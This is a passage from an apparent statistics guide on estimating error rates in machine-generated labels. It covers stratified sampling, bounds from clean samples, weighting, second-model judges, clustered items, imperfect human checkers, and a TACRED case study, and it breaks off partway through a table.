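The best evidence on how often this goes wrong comes from *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues took datasets that people had already labeled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each sampling method selected. One dataset contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, and people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. An automatic judge scored every answer, and Liu and colleagues sorted each system's answers into ten strata by score. They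 compared dividing 250 checks in proportion to stratum size with dividing them by a Neyman-type rule that used the judge's scores to predict where human verdicts would vary.

The second method had a lower mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The largest increase came from a system whose highest-scoring answers looked almost certain to be supported, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 checks to 5. However, people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. The same could happen with moral labels if a model is confidently wrong about some value.

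Other studies found smaller effects. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped items into strata by how much a model's answers varied in meaning. Proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of that of simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%, close to what the true variances would have achieved. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, estimates from 200 checks were typically off by 2.41 percentage points under Neyman allocation based on the true error rates, only 0.05 points less than under proportional allocation. Most of the answers were in one stratum, so moving checks between strata could help little.

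A split of about 138 and 62, halfway between the proportional split of 160 and 40 and the Neyman split of 117 and 83, keeps most of the Neyman split's benefit with less risk. If the guessed error rates of 2% and 20% are right, it cuts the variance by 27% relative to a simple random sample, compared with 30% for the Neyman split. If the strata don't differ at all, it raises the variance by 6%, compared with 19% for the Neyman split. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, and a researcher without good evidence about the error rates should probably keep that allocation.

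### The price is a weaker upper bound

Now suppose the researcher checks 50 easy and 50 hard items and finds no errors. If the true error rates are p₁ for easy items and p₂ for hard ones, the chance of this result is

(1 − p₁)⁵⁰ × (1 − p₂)⁵⁰

The upper bound is the highest overall rate, 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₂, for which the chance of a clean sample is still at least 5%. Raising either rate reduces that chance equally, but an extra point of error among the easy items adds four times as much to the overall rate. The overall rate is therefore highest when all the errors are among the easy items. The bound for 50 clean easy items is 5.82%, so the overall bound is 0.8 × 5.82%, or 4.65%. A simple random sample of 63 clean items would give almost the same bound, so the equal split wastes more than a third of its 100 checks.

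The table shows both effects for different ways of dividing 100 checks:

| Easy items checked | Hard items checked | Variance compared with simple random, if the rates are 2% and 20% | Upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | −10% | 3.0% |
| 58 | 42 | −30% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 50 | −28% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 80 | +34% | 11.1% |
| 0 | 100 | no estimate | 80.6% |

The last two columns apply to different situations. If 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a sample of 50 would almost always include at least one error. A sample with no errors therefore suggests that the hard items were easier than the researcher thought, in which case the extra checks on them were a poor use of effort.

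A researcher could get a tighter bound by assuming that easy items have an error rate no higher than that of hard ones. With 50 clean items from each stratum, the worst case would then be an equal error rate in both, and the bound would return to 3.0%. But the researcher would need evidence from outside the sample to defend that assumption, and the confident mistakes found by Liu and colleagues are a reason to doubt it.

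If the sample contains errors, there is more than one way to calculate a bound. With 1 error in 50 easy items and 10 in 50 hard ones, the estimated error rate is 5.6%. A simple method calculates an exact bound for each stratum at 97.5% confidence, so that the risks of each bound being too low add up to 5%. These bounds are 10.7% and 33.7%, and their weighted average gives an overall bound of 15.3%. A simple random sample of 100 with 6 errors would give a bound of 11.5%.

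This method is too cautious because it assumes the worst in both strata at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a tighter method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, which tests each possible overall rate against every way of splitting the errors among the strata. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* applies similar reasoning to votes, taking the largest P-value over every distribution of miscounts among precincts that would change the result. The normal approximation is much easier and gives a bound of 8.8% for the same sample, but it relies on a single error to estimate how much the verdicts vary in 80% of the dataset.

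Choi and colleagues explain the conflict in general terms. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance, while proportional allocation minimizes the width of a guarantee that holds whatever the strata's error rates are. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), an audit method for benchmark contamination, always reports both a conservative interval and a large-sample one. Reporting both would also be sensible for label checks with unequal sampling.

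### Checking only the doubtful labels

In the last row of the table, every check goes to hard items. This is a common way to review machine labels: people check the ones the model was unsure about and accept the rest. Even if all 100 checked labels are right, every easy label could still be wrong, so the bound is 80.6%. An error rate that high is implausible, but the evidence against it comes from outside the sample.

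Reviewing only doubtful labels can still be an excellent way to repair a dataset. At the same error rates as before, a set of 3,000 labels contains 168 errors, 120 of them among the 600 hard items. Checking and correcting all 600 would lower the overall error rate from 5.6% to 1.6%. Correcting 600 random items would remove only about 34 errors and lower the rate to 4.5%.

To show that the repair worked, the researcher also needs to check a random sample of the other 2,400 labels. If the sample has 59 labels and all are correct, the bound on the error rate for the easy items is just under 5%. Since the hard items have been corrected, the bound for the whole dataset is about 4%. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) combined a review of low-confidence cases with a random check when they built reference answers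 for clinical trial documents.

### Reweighting an unequal sample

A sample that favors difficult items can still give an unbiased estimate if the researcher knows each item's probability of selection, π, and counts each checked item as 1/π items. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

Suppose the researcher checks 100 of the 600 hard items and 100 of the 2,400 easy ones, and finds 20 hard errors and 2 easy errors. The raw error rate is 22 out of 200, or 11%. But a hard item had a 1 in 6 chance of selection and an easy item had a 1 in 24 chance:

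| | Errors found | Each one counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Easy | 2 | 24 | 48 |

The total is 168 errors in 3,000 labels, or 5.6%. With fixed strata, this method gives the same result as the weighted average of the strata's error rates, but it also works when every item has its own probability of being checked.

The method fails if some items have no chance of selection, because no weight can correct for a probability of zero. Very small probabilities also cause problems. If each easy item had a 1% chance of selection, one error found among them would count as 100 and raise the estimate by 3.3 percentage points. The method by Gao and colleagues therefore sets a minimum probability. Above that minimum, it selects items in proportion to the predicted standard deviation of the human verdict, which is Neyman's rule applied to single items.

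The items also have to be drawn at random with known probabilities. A reviewer who picks items that look suspicious can't work out afterward how likely each choice was. To use such hunches, a researcher can have the reviewer score every item first and then have a computer draw the sample with probabilities based on the scores.

Selecting items by model confidence can save work. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a model's labels and its stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. This method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in three tasks, on politeness, stance and bias.

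If a pilot's results determine the final allocation, ordinary intervals can be too narrow. Liu and colleagues tried such an allocation on the 19 question-answering systems, reusing the pilot's labels in the final estimate. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

### Using a second model's verdicts

A second model can review every label cheaply, and a researcher can use its verdicts without assuming they are correct. **Prediction-powered inference** starts with the share of all labels that the second model rejects, then corrects it using the average difference between human and machine verdicts in a random sample that people have also checked.

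Suppose a second model rejects 400 of 3,000 labels, or 13.3%. People check a random sample of 200 labels and reject 13, or 6.5%, while the model rejects 32 of the same 200, or 16%. The estimated error rate is 13.3% + (6.5% − 16%) = 3.8%. This is lower than the 6.5% from the human check because the model rejected a larger share of the sample than of the whole dataset.

A full correction may be too strong. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that multiplies the second model's verdicts by a coefficient λ, chosen according to how well they predict the human verdicts. If λ is 0, only the human verdicts count. If the second model rejects 70% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones, and the true error rate is 5.6%, the full correction (λ = 1) roughly doubles the variance compared with using the human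 verdicts alone. The best value of λ is 0.27, which cuts the variance by 16% and gives an estimate of 5.8% in the example.

That gain is small for a model that catches most of the errors. When errors are rare, most of the labels it rejects are correct, even with a 10% false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 2%, the best λ would cut the variance by 45%.

Fisch and colleagues also apply the correction separately in each stratum, because a model may judge some kinds of item well and others badly. Mozer and colleagues derive the matching version of Neyman's rule, in which σⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between the human and machine verdicts. This rule assigns more human checks to strata where that difference varies more. If a model is always wrong in the same way within a stratum, few checks are needed there, because a small sample can measure its bias.

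Stratifying and correcting mostly use the same information, so doing both adds little. In tests by Liu and colleagues, after the items were divided into ten strata by score, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Stratifying is simpler, and its final estimate uses only human verdicts.

Another approach uses the human checks to measure the second model's mistakes, then relies on that model's verdicts for the estimate. Choi and colleagues compared this with direct human checking for 56 pairs of models, in which one model answered exam questions and the other judged the answers. The approach needed fewer human labels for only 6 pairs, even under favorable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it this way would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

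### How many human reviews can a second model replace?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a sample size formula for this kind of two-stage design. A model first rates all N items. People then review a random subset, chosen so that each item has a known probability π of selection. The estimate uses a prediction of the human rating for every item and, for each reviewed item, adds the human rating minus the prediction, divided by π. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimator because it is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. Since the researcher sets the probabilities, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

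Let n* be the number of human reviews the study would need without the model, and let R² be the squared correlation between the predicted and actual human ratings. The two designs are equally precise when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

The researcher solves this for π, and the number of human reviews is πN. For n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, people need to review 93 items if the model rates 400, and 65 if it rates 2,000. Rating more items can't reduce the number of reviews below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

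An R² of 0.7 would be very high for rare label errors. The second model in the earlier example, which catches 70% of wrong labels and rejects 10% of right ones, has an R² of 0.16. For a dataset of 3,000 labels, using that model would reduce the number of human reviews from 200 to about 170.

Kim then lets the review probability π differ between two strata. In the worked example, each stratum has 500 items, R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and n* is 200. The design with the fewest reviews has people check 33 items in the first stratum and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195 reviews, but that design puts most of them in the stratum where the model is already reliable. By the same formula, using one probability for both strata would take 102 reviews, so letting it differ saves 8.

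In the cases Kim examined, stratifying saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews when R² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but only about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. These savings follow the same limit as in Neyman's rule, ((r − 1)/(r + 1))², where r is the ratio of the two strata's standard deviations of prediction error. Each standard deviation is proportional to √(1 − R²), so r is 2.12 in the first case and 1.32 in the second, which gives limits of 12.9% and 1.9%.

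The savings are smaller than the 23% that Neyman allocation gains over proportional allocation in the easy-and-hard example, mainly because Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata. When people check labels for errors, their verdicts usually vary more in the stratum with more errors, so a researcher who expects very different error rates should calculate the saving from those rates instead of using Kim's percentages.

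The formula requires an R² from earlier data, and Kim warns that an overestimate leads to too few human reviews. If a researcher plans for R² = 0.7 with 2,000 machine ratings and the true value is 0.5, the 65 human reviews combined with those ratings give the precision of about 126 human reviews alone, instead of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². The formula is based on the variance of an estimate, not an exact upper bound, so a researcher can't use it to calculate how many clean items would rule out a particular error rate.

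## How many independent items does a sample really contain?

A random sample of 200 items contains 200 independent items if the checker drew each one separately from the whole dataset. If the checker instead drew groups of related items, such as every label from a few dilemmas, the sample is usually equivalent to fewer than 200 independent items. For example, 683 labels from 100 randomly chosen situations carry about as much information as 315 independent labels if errors within a situation have a correlation of 0.2.

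The binomial formula multiplies the separate chances for each label, which is valid only if errors are independent. Errors are often not independent when labels share a story, a template or a prompt. If a model writes ten versions of the dilemma about lying for your sister and mistakes the lie for honesty in one of them, it may well make the same mistake in the other nine. If the model misreads who is lying to whom in a dilemma with seven value labels, several of those labels could be wrong.

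Researchers often build moral datasets by writing variants of a smaller set of scenarios. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) has 60 scenarios about killing, lawbreaking and deception, with ten variants of each of six actions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses altered versions of existing dilemmas. The altered versions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.90 to their originals, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.27 for random pairs.

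### When the grouping matters

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 labels, ten from each of 300 seed stories, and 240 of the labels are wrong. If a checker draws 100 labels separately at random, the chance of finding any given number of errors depends only on how many labels are wrong, so it is the same whether the errors are scattered across the stories or all come from 24 of them. The exact bounds for separately drawn items therefore hold without any assumption about how the errors arose.

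Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, make the same point about economic data. They argue that how researchers drew the sample should determine whether they adjust for groups, and that the data alone can't settle it. They would also adjust when treatments are assigned to whole groups, but that doesn't happen in a label check. In their simulated example, units from 100 groups were drawn individually at random. The unadjusted standard error was correct, and the usual adjustment made it 25 times as large.

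Grouping by story matters only when the checker draws stories and reviews several labels from each, or when the researcher wants to know how often the model would mislabel new stories. In the second case, the 300 existing stories are themselves a sample, but spreading the checks across stories still helps. If ρ, the correlation of errors within a story, is 0.2, then 200 labels drawn separately from the 3,000 give as much information as about 179 independent labels, while 200 labels from 20 whole stories give only as much as 71.

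### The design effect

The correlation ρ is 0 if errors within a group are independent and 1 if the labels in a group are either all right or all wrong. If the error rate is p and one label in a group is wrong, the chance that another is wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 5% and ρ = 0.2, that chance is 24%.

Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict. The number of errors among m independent labels has a variance of mσ². In a group, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels adds ρσ², so the variance becomes

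mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would estimate the error rate equally well.

A human study by Sorensen and colleagues covered 683 values, rights and duties from 100 situations. A label check with the same structure would average 6.83 labels per situation. If the correlation between labels within a situation is ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5.83 × 0.2, or 2.17, and the effective sample size is 683/2.17, or about 315.

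| Correlation of errors, ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 683 |
| 0.05 | 1.29 | 529 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 431 |
| 0.2 | 2.17 | 315 |
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 174 |
| 1 | 6.83 | 100 |

These figures assume groups of equal size. Uneven groups give a smaller effective sample size because large groups contribute more correlated pairs. If the number of labels per situation had a standard deviation of 3, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.2 would fall to about 281.

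### How large is the correlation?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors on three benchmarks with and without an adjustment for groups. Squaring the ratio of the adjusted to the unadjusted standard error gives the design effect, and the formula then gives an approximate ρ.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Approximate ρ |
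|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Templates can produce even stronger dependence. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.896, and more than 5,000 questions provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that dependence had almost no effect in Chatbot Arena, where users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

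All these figures describe how models or chatbots scored, and wrong labels may be more or less strongly correlated than those scores. The correlation can also change when a score is converted to a yes-or-no verdict. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a model's scores on questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of about zero, but the correlation was 0.064 when each score was recorded only as being in the top tenth or not. A researcher should therefore estimate ρ from the accept-or-reject verdicts rather than from, for example, checkers' ratings on a five-point scale.

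### A clean sample from 20 seeds

Suppose a checker draws 20 seed stories at random, reviews ten labels from each and finds no errors. If the labels from one seed are always all right or all wrong, nine of the ten checks per seed add no information. The sample then counts as 20 independent items, and the upper bound on the error rate is 13.9%.

The bound for less extreme cases depends on ρ:

| Assumption about errors within a seed | Upper bound from 200 clean labels |
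|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5% |
| ρ = 0.2, beta-binomial model | 2.8% |
| ρ = 0.2, effective sample size of 71 | 4.1% |
| Always occur together | 13.9% |

The middle rows differ because the design effect measures variance, which doesn't determine the chance of finding no errors. A beta-binomial model draws each seed's error rate from a beta distribution and calculates that chance directly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends this model for test prompts built from templates. The model spreads some errors thinly across many seeds, where a checker would probably notice at least one. With the same ρ, the hardest arrangement of errors to detect would give a bound of 4.3%, so the effective sample size is a fairly safe shortcut here.

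But a sample with no errors gives no information about the correlation ρ. Without evidence from elsewhere, the only safe bound is 13.9%, which holds for any correlation because the share of seeds with at least one wrong label can't be smaller than the share of wrong labels.

### From 20 scenarios to 1,090 samples

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested whether language models could help people reason about moral problems. They used two versions of GPT-4o to write scenarios, possible actions and their consequences. For each scenario, a model turned five values, such as loyalty and fairness, into specific rules of conduct. For each action and rule, it then wrote one argument that the action satisfied the rule and one that the action contradicted it. This gave ten arguments per action and 1,090 arguments from 20 scenarios, or about 54 per scenario. People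 judged whether each argument was correct.

A badly written rule could affect about 11 arguments, and a confusing scenario could affect all 54. If a later checker sampled from scenarios like these and errors within a scenario had a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the design effect would be 11.7, and the 1,090 arguments would carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. Writing more arguments for the same scenarios would hardly help, because the effective sample size would only approach the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which is 100 here.

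The study's other task had 200 samples, five from each of 40 scenarios. With the same correlation, those 200 would count as 111 independent items, which is more than the 1,090 samples would count as.

The true correlation could be lower than 0.2. An argument that an action satisfies a rule and an argument that it contradicts the rule are rarely both correct, so some verdicts within a scenario are negatively correlated. When Galatolo and colleagues trained a classifier on the verdicts, they accounted for the grouping by keeping the training and validation scenarios separate. A checker should also avoid sampling consecutive arguments, since 200 in a row would cover only about four scenarios.

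### Judgments are not items

If three people each check the same 200 items, they make 600 judgments, but n is still 200. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%. Using 600 would give 0.5%, which would be justified only if they had checked 600 different items. Extra checkers can make the verdict on each item more reliable, but they add no information about items outside the sample.

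Repeated answers from a model to the same item also provide less information than the same number of independent answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety test that collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted 4 prompts as failures. The exact two-sided interval for the prompt failure rate is 0.3% to 3.1%, and having 1,640 responses doesn't narrow it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a test in which models rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

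Having the same few people check every item adds another kind of dependence, because a strict checker is strict throughout. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) used real human ratings to simulate comparisons between models. In one dataset, the same raters had labeled comments in batches of 20. When the batches were ignored, 500 judgments seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but 2,500 were needed in a simulation that kept the batches together.

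### More items or more checkers?

The design effect also shows what a fixed number of judgments can buy. Here the item is the group, m is the number of people who check it, and ρ is the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same item. If that correlation is 0.5, a budget of 600 judgments gives:

| Checkers per item | Different items | Equivalent number of items checked once |
|---|---|---|
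| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 300 |
| 5 | 120 | 200 |

Assigning one checker per item is the most efficient way to estimate how often people reject the labels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for ranking systems, where rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations of comparisons between two models, the smallest adequate budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item, but the best split between items and ratings depended on what they measured. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of that work, recommends adding items to match the majority's verdict and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. A spot check that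 counts wrong labels is closer to the first case. But one checker can't test a label that is itself a claim about how people divide over a dilemma.

The table compares only precision. One person's verdicts may also be mistaken in a consistent direction, and more items wouldn't fix that.

### Drawing and analyzing a grouped sample

The simplest remedy is to draw items separately from the full list. Another is to draw 200 groups and check one random item from each, which gives 200 independent verdicts. If the groups differ in size, items in small groups are more likely to be selected, so the estimate needs weights. The second design can't show whether errors cluster, because it never includes two items from the same group.

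Checking several labels per group can still be the better use of time, since the checker reads each dilemma only once. Suppose reading takes 60 seconds and judging a label takes 15. With ρ = 0.2, one label per dilemma gives 48 independent labels an hour. Four per dilemma give 120 labels, worth 75 independent ones. If reading takes c₁ seconds and judging takes c₂, the most efficient number per group is

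m = √(c₁(1 − ρ) / (c₂ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the best number falls to two.

A grouped sample needs an interval calculated by group. Miller's clustered standard error is equivalent to

√(Σ(kⱼ − mⱼp̂)²) / n

where kⱼ is the number of errors among the mⱼ items checked in group j. Suppose a check of ten labels from each of 20 seeds finds six errors in one seed, two in another and none in the rest. The estimated error rate is 4%. The clustered standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the grouping is ignored, and the approximate upper bound is 9.0%. The ordinary exact bound for 8 errors in 200 would be 7.1%.

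With so few groups, even the adjusted figure depends heavily on which seeds were drawn. If the checker had drawn a seed with no errors instead of the one with six, the estimate would have been 1% and the adjusted bound 2.6%. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a common minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of standard error. They warn that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%.

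Bowyer and colleagues found that neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals had the right coverage in small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model did, though the simulated data came from that model. A more cautious method treats each seed as one item and counts it as wrong if it contains any error. In the example, 2 of the 20 seeds would be wrong, and the exact upper bound would be 28%.

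It is better to spread the checks across more seeds. Two labels from each of 100 seeds also make 200 checks. With ρ = 0.2, they are worth about 167 independent labels, and the researcher can estimate ρ from the pairs if the sample contains enough errors.

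## What if the human checkers are wrong or disagree?

When checkers make mistakes, the share of labels they reject differs from the error rate, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 labels rules out error rates above 3.0% if the checkers never miss a wrong label, but only rates above 4.2% if they catch 70% of wrong labels. Disagreement can matter even more. Three ordinary checkers can reject 3%, 7% or 21% of the same labels, depending on whether rejecting a label takes all three of them, at least two, or just one.

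### How mistakes change the count

A checker's sensitivity, s, is the chance of rejecting a wrong label, and specificity, t, is the chance of passing a right one. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the share that the checker rejects is

r = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

The first term is the wrong labels that the checker catches, and the second is the right labels that the checker rejects by mistake.

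If a dataset of 3,000 labels has 240 errors, a checker who catches 70% of wrong labels and passes 95% of right ones would reject 168 wrong labels and 138 right ones after reviewing the whole dataset. Those 306 rejections would put the estimated error rate at 10.2%, when the true rate is 8%.

| True error rate | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.3% |
| 8% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 18.0% |
| 30% | 24.5% |

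The measured rate is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with a language model as the checker. By the paper's formula, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at an error rate of (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), which is 14.3% here. Most datasets worth using have a lower error rate than that, so this checker would usually overstate it.

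### A clean sample from imperfect checkers

If all 100 labels in a sample pass, the exact upper bound of 2.95% applies to r, the share of labels that these checkers would reject. Since r is at least the error rate p times the checkers' sensitivity s, p is at most 2.95% divided by s, or 4.2% if the sensitivity is 70%. The bound holds for any specificity, because false rejections only make a clean sample less likely. A checker who rejects 5% of right labels would pass 100 in a row less than 1% of the time, so a clean sample also suggests that the checker rarely rejects anything.

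Sensitivity depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that the AI had supposedly found in it, but the researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell of the table, but 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. If checkers found no errors in a sample of 100, the upper bounds on the error rate at those three sensitivities would be 3.6%, 3.8% and 9.5%. Deciding whether "professionalism" fits an action is probably closer to applying a rule than to spotting a typo, although the experiment used too few tables for us to conclude much about each kind of error.

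A researcher can estimate the checkers' sensitivity by planting labels known to be wrong among the real ones. If the checkers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 70%, but it could be as low as 55.4%, the exact lower limit at 97.5% confidence. The upper bound on r at the same confidence is 3.6%. Dividing 3.6% by 55.4% gives an error rate of at most 6.5%, with 95% confidence overall. If the checkers had caught all 50, the bound would be 3.9%.

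Planted errors are often easier to notice than real ones. Replacing "loyalty" with "creativity" tests whether the checker is paying attention, but a model's own mistakes are usually more plausible, so the measured sensitivity may be too high.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When the sample contains rejections, solving the equation for p gives an estimate of the true error rate:

p = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

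This correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For the checker who rejects 10.2% of the labels, it gives an error rate of (0.102 − 0.05)/0.65, or 8%. Subtracting 0.05 removes the false rejections, and dividing by 0.65 adjusts for the errors the checker missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A checker with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 80% has a denominator of 0.2, which multiplies sampling error by five. If s + t is 1, the checker rejects right and wrong labels equally often, and no formula can recover the error rate.

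The estimate is also negative whenever the share of labels the checkers reject is below their false-positive rate (one minus their specificity). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a model's judgments of which pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 3.2%, and the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was lower than that. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge found no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover errors from a count of zero, but an upper bound can still allow for them. If checkers have a sensitivity of 20%, roughly what that study measured for its judge, and find no errors in a sample of 100, the upper bound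 on the error rate is 14.8%.

### What the correction costs

The sensitivity and specificity in the formula are themselves estimates. To obtain them, the researcher needs a calibration set, a group of labels whose correctness is already known. If it has m₁ wrong labels and m₀ right ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²

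Lee and colleagues give this formula for accuracy instead of the error rate, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity here.

Suppose the checkers reject 20 of 200 labels. In the calibration set, they rejected 35 of 50 wrong labels and accepted 95 of 100 right ones.

| Estimate | Error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.0% | 2.1 points |
| Corrected, treating s and t as known | 7.7% | 3.3 points |
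| Corrected, including uncertainty in s and t | 7.7% | 4.6 points |

The estimate in the last row is about as precise as one from a perfect checker reviewing 34 items, although it took 200 checks plus 150 for calibration. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from specificity, because right labels are much more common than wrong ones. Calibrating on more right labels and fewer wrong ones would therefore be better. Lee and colleagues propose a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to choose the split.

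Several recent studies had too few calibration labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity in one film catalog, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration items for each of two versions of a test. After correction, the interval for the difference between the versions ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

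The correction also assumes that the checkers are as accurate on the dataset as on the calibration set. If the calibration errors are mostly obvious and the dataset's are mostly subtle, the corrected error rate will be wrong in a way the standard error doesn't reflect. For a check of 100 or 200 labels, improving the checkers' training is probably a better use of time than correcting their results. But a small set of planted errors is still worth including, because it can reveal whether the checkers approve nearly everything.

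### TACRED: did the checkers change, or the criterion?

TACRED, a dataset unrelated to morality, contains 106,264 sentences. Crowdworkers labeled each one with the relationship between two marked words or phrases, such as a person and an employer, or with "no relation". The dataset's creators then checked 300 random sentences and judged 93.3% of the labels correct. That is 20 errors, which gives an exact two-sided interval of 4.1% to 10.1% for the error rate.

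In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) later had new crowdworkers relabel the whole dataset. The new labels differed from the original ones in 23.9% of the retained sentences, far above that interval.

One explanation is that the first checkers missed most of the errors. If they rejected no correct labels and caught only 28% of the wrong ones, they would have measured a true error rate of 23.9% as 6.7%. But Stoica and colleagues did choose their workers carefully. Each worker had to get a perfect score on a qualification test, and every fifth sentence had a known answer. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who got 80% or fewer of those sentences right.

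But Stoica and colleagues also changed what counted as correct. In "Holly showed off her jewelry", "Holly" and "her" refer to the same person. The original guidelines were unclear about such pairs, so the researchers extended an existing label to cover them. These sentences made up nearly 10% of TACRED. They also extended the label for the city of an organization's headquarters to any city where it had a branch. This and similar changes increased the number of organization-location labels by an average of 67.5%. The researchers also removed about 13,700 sentences they considered too ambiguous.

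An earlier study, *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), helps separate the two explanations because it changed the checkers but kept the original guidelines. Trained linguists reviewed the sentences on which at least half of 49 models disagreed with the official label. In the test set, they revised 960 labels, about half of those they reviewed. That is 6.2% of the test set's 15,509 labels, not counting any errors in easier sentences.

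The linguists also reviewed 427 easy sentences and revised the labels of 38, all of which had named a relationship. If the other labels naming a relationship were wrong equally often, the total error rate would be about 7.4%. To reach 23.9%, about 22% of the remaining "no relation" labels would also have to be wrong, but the linguists found no errors in the 20 easy ones they reviewed. Twenty is a small sample, and those sentences were among the easiest, so the true rate under the original guidelines could be well above 7.4%. Even so, the new criterion probably explains much of the gap.

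The error rate found in moral labels could also depend on the checkers' instructions. If one check accepts the label "loyalty" for any favor to a friend and a later check requires a real sacrifice, the later check will find more errors in the same dataset. A paper that reports an error rate should therefore include the instructions its checkers followed.

### Majority, unanimity or anyone

When several people check each item, the researcher needs a rule for combining their verdicts. A strict rule accepts a label only if every checker approves it. A majority rule accepts it if most do. A lenient rule accepts any label that at least one checker finds defensible.

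Suppose three people check each label independently. As before, each catches 70% of wrong labels and passes 95% of right ones.

| Label accepted if | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Share rejected if 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 97.3% | 14.3% | 20.9% |
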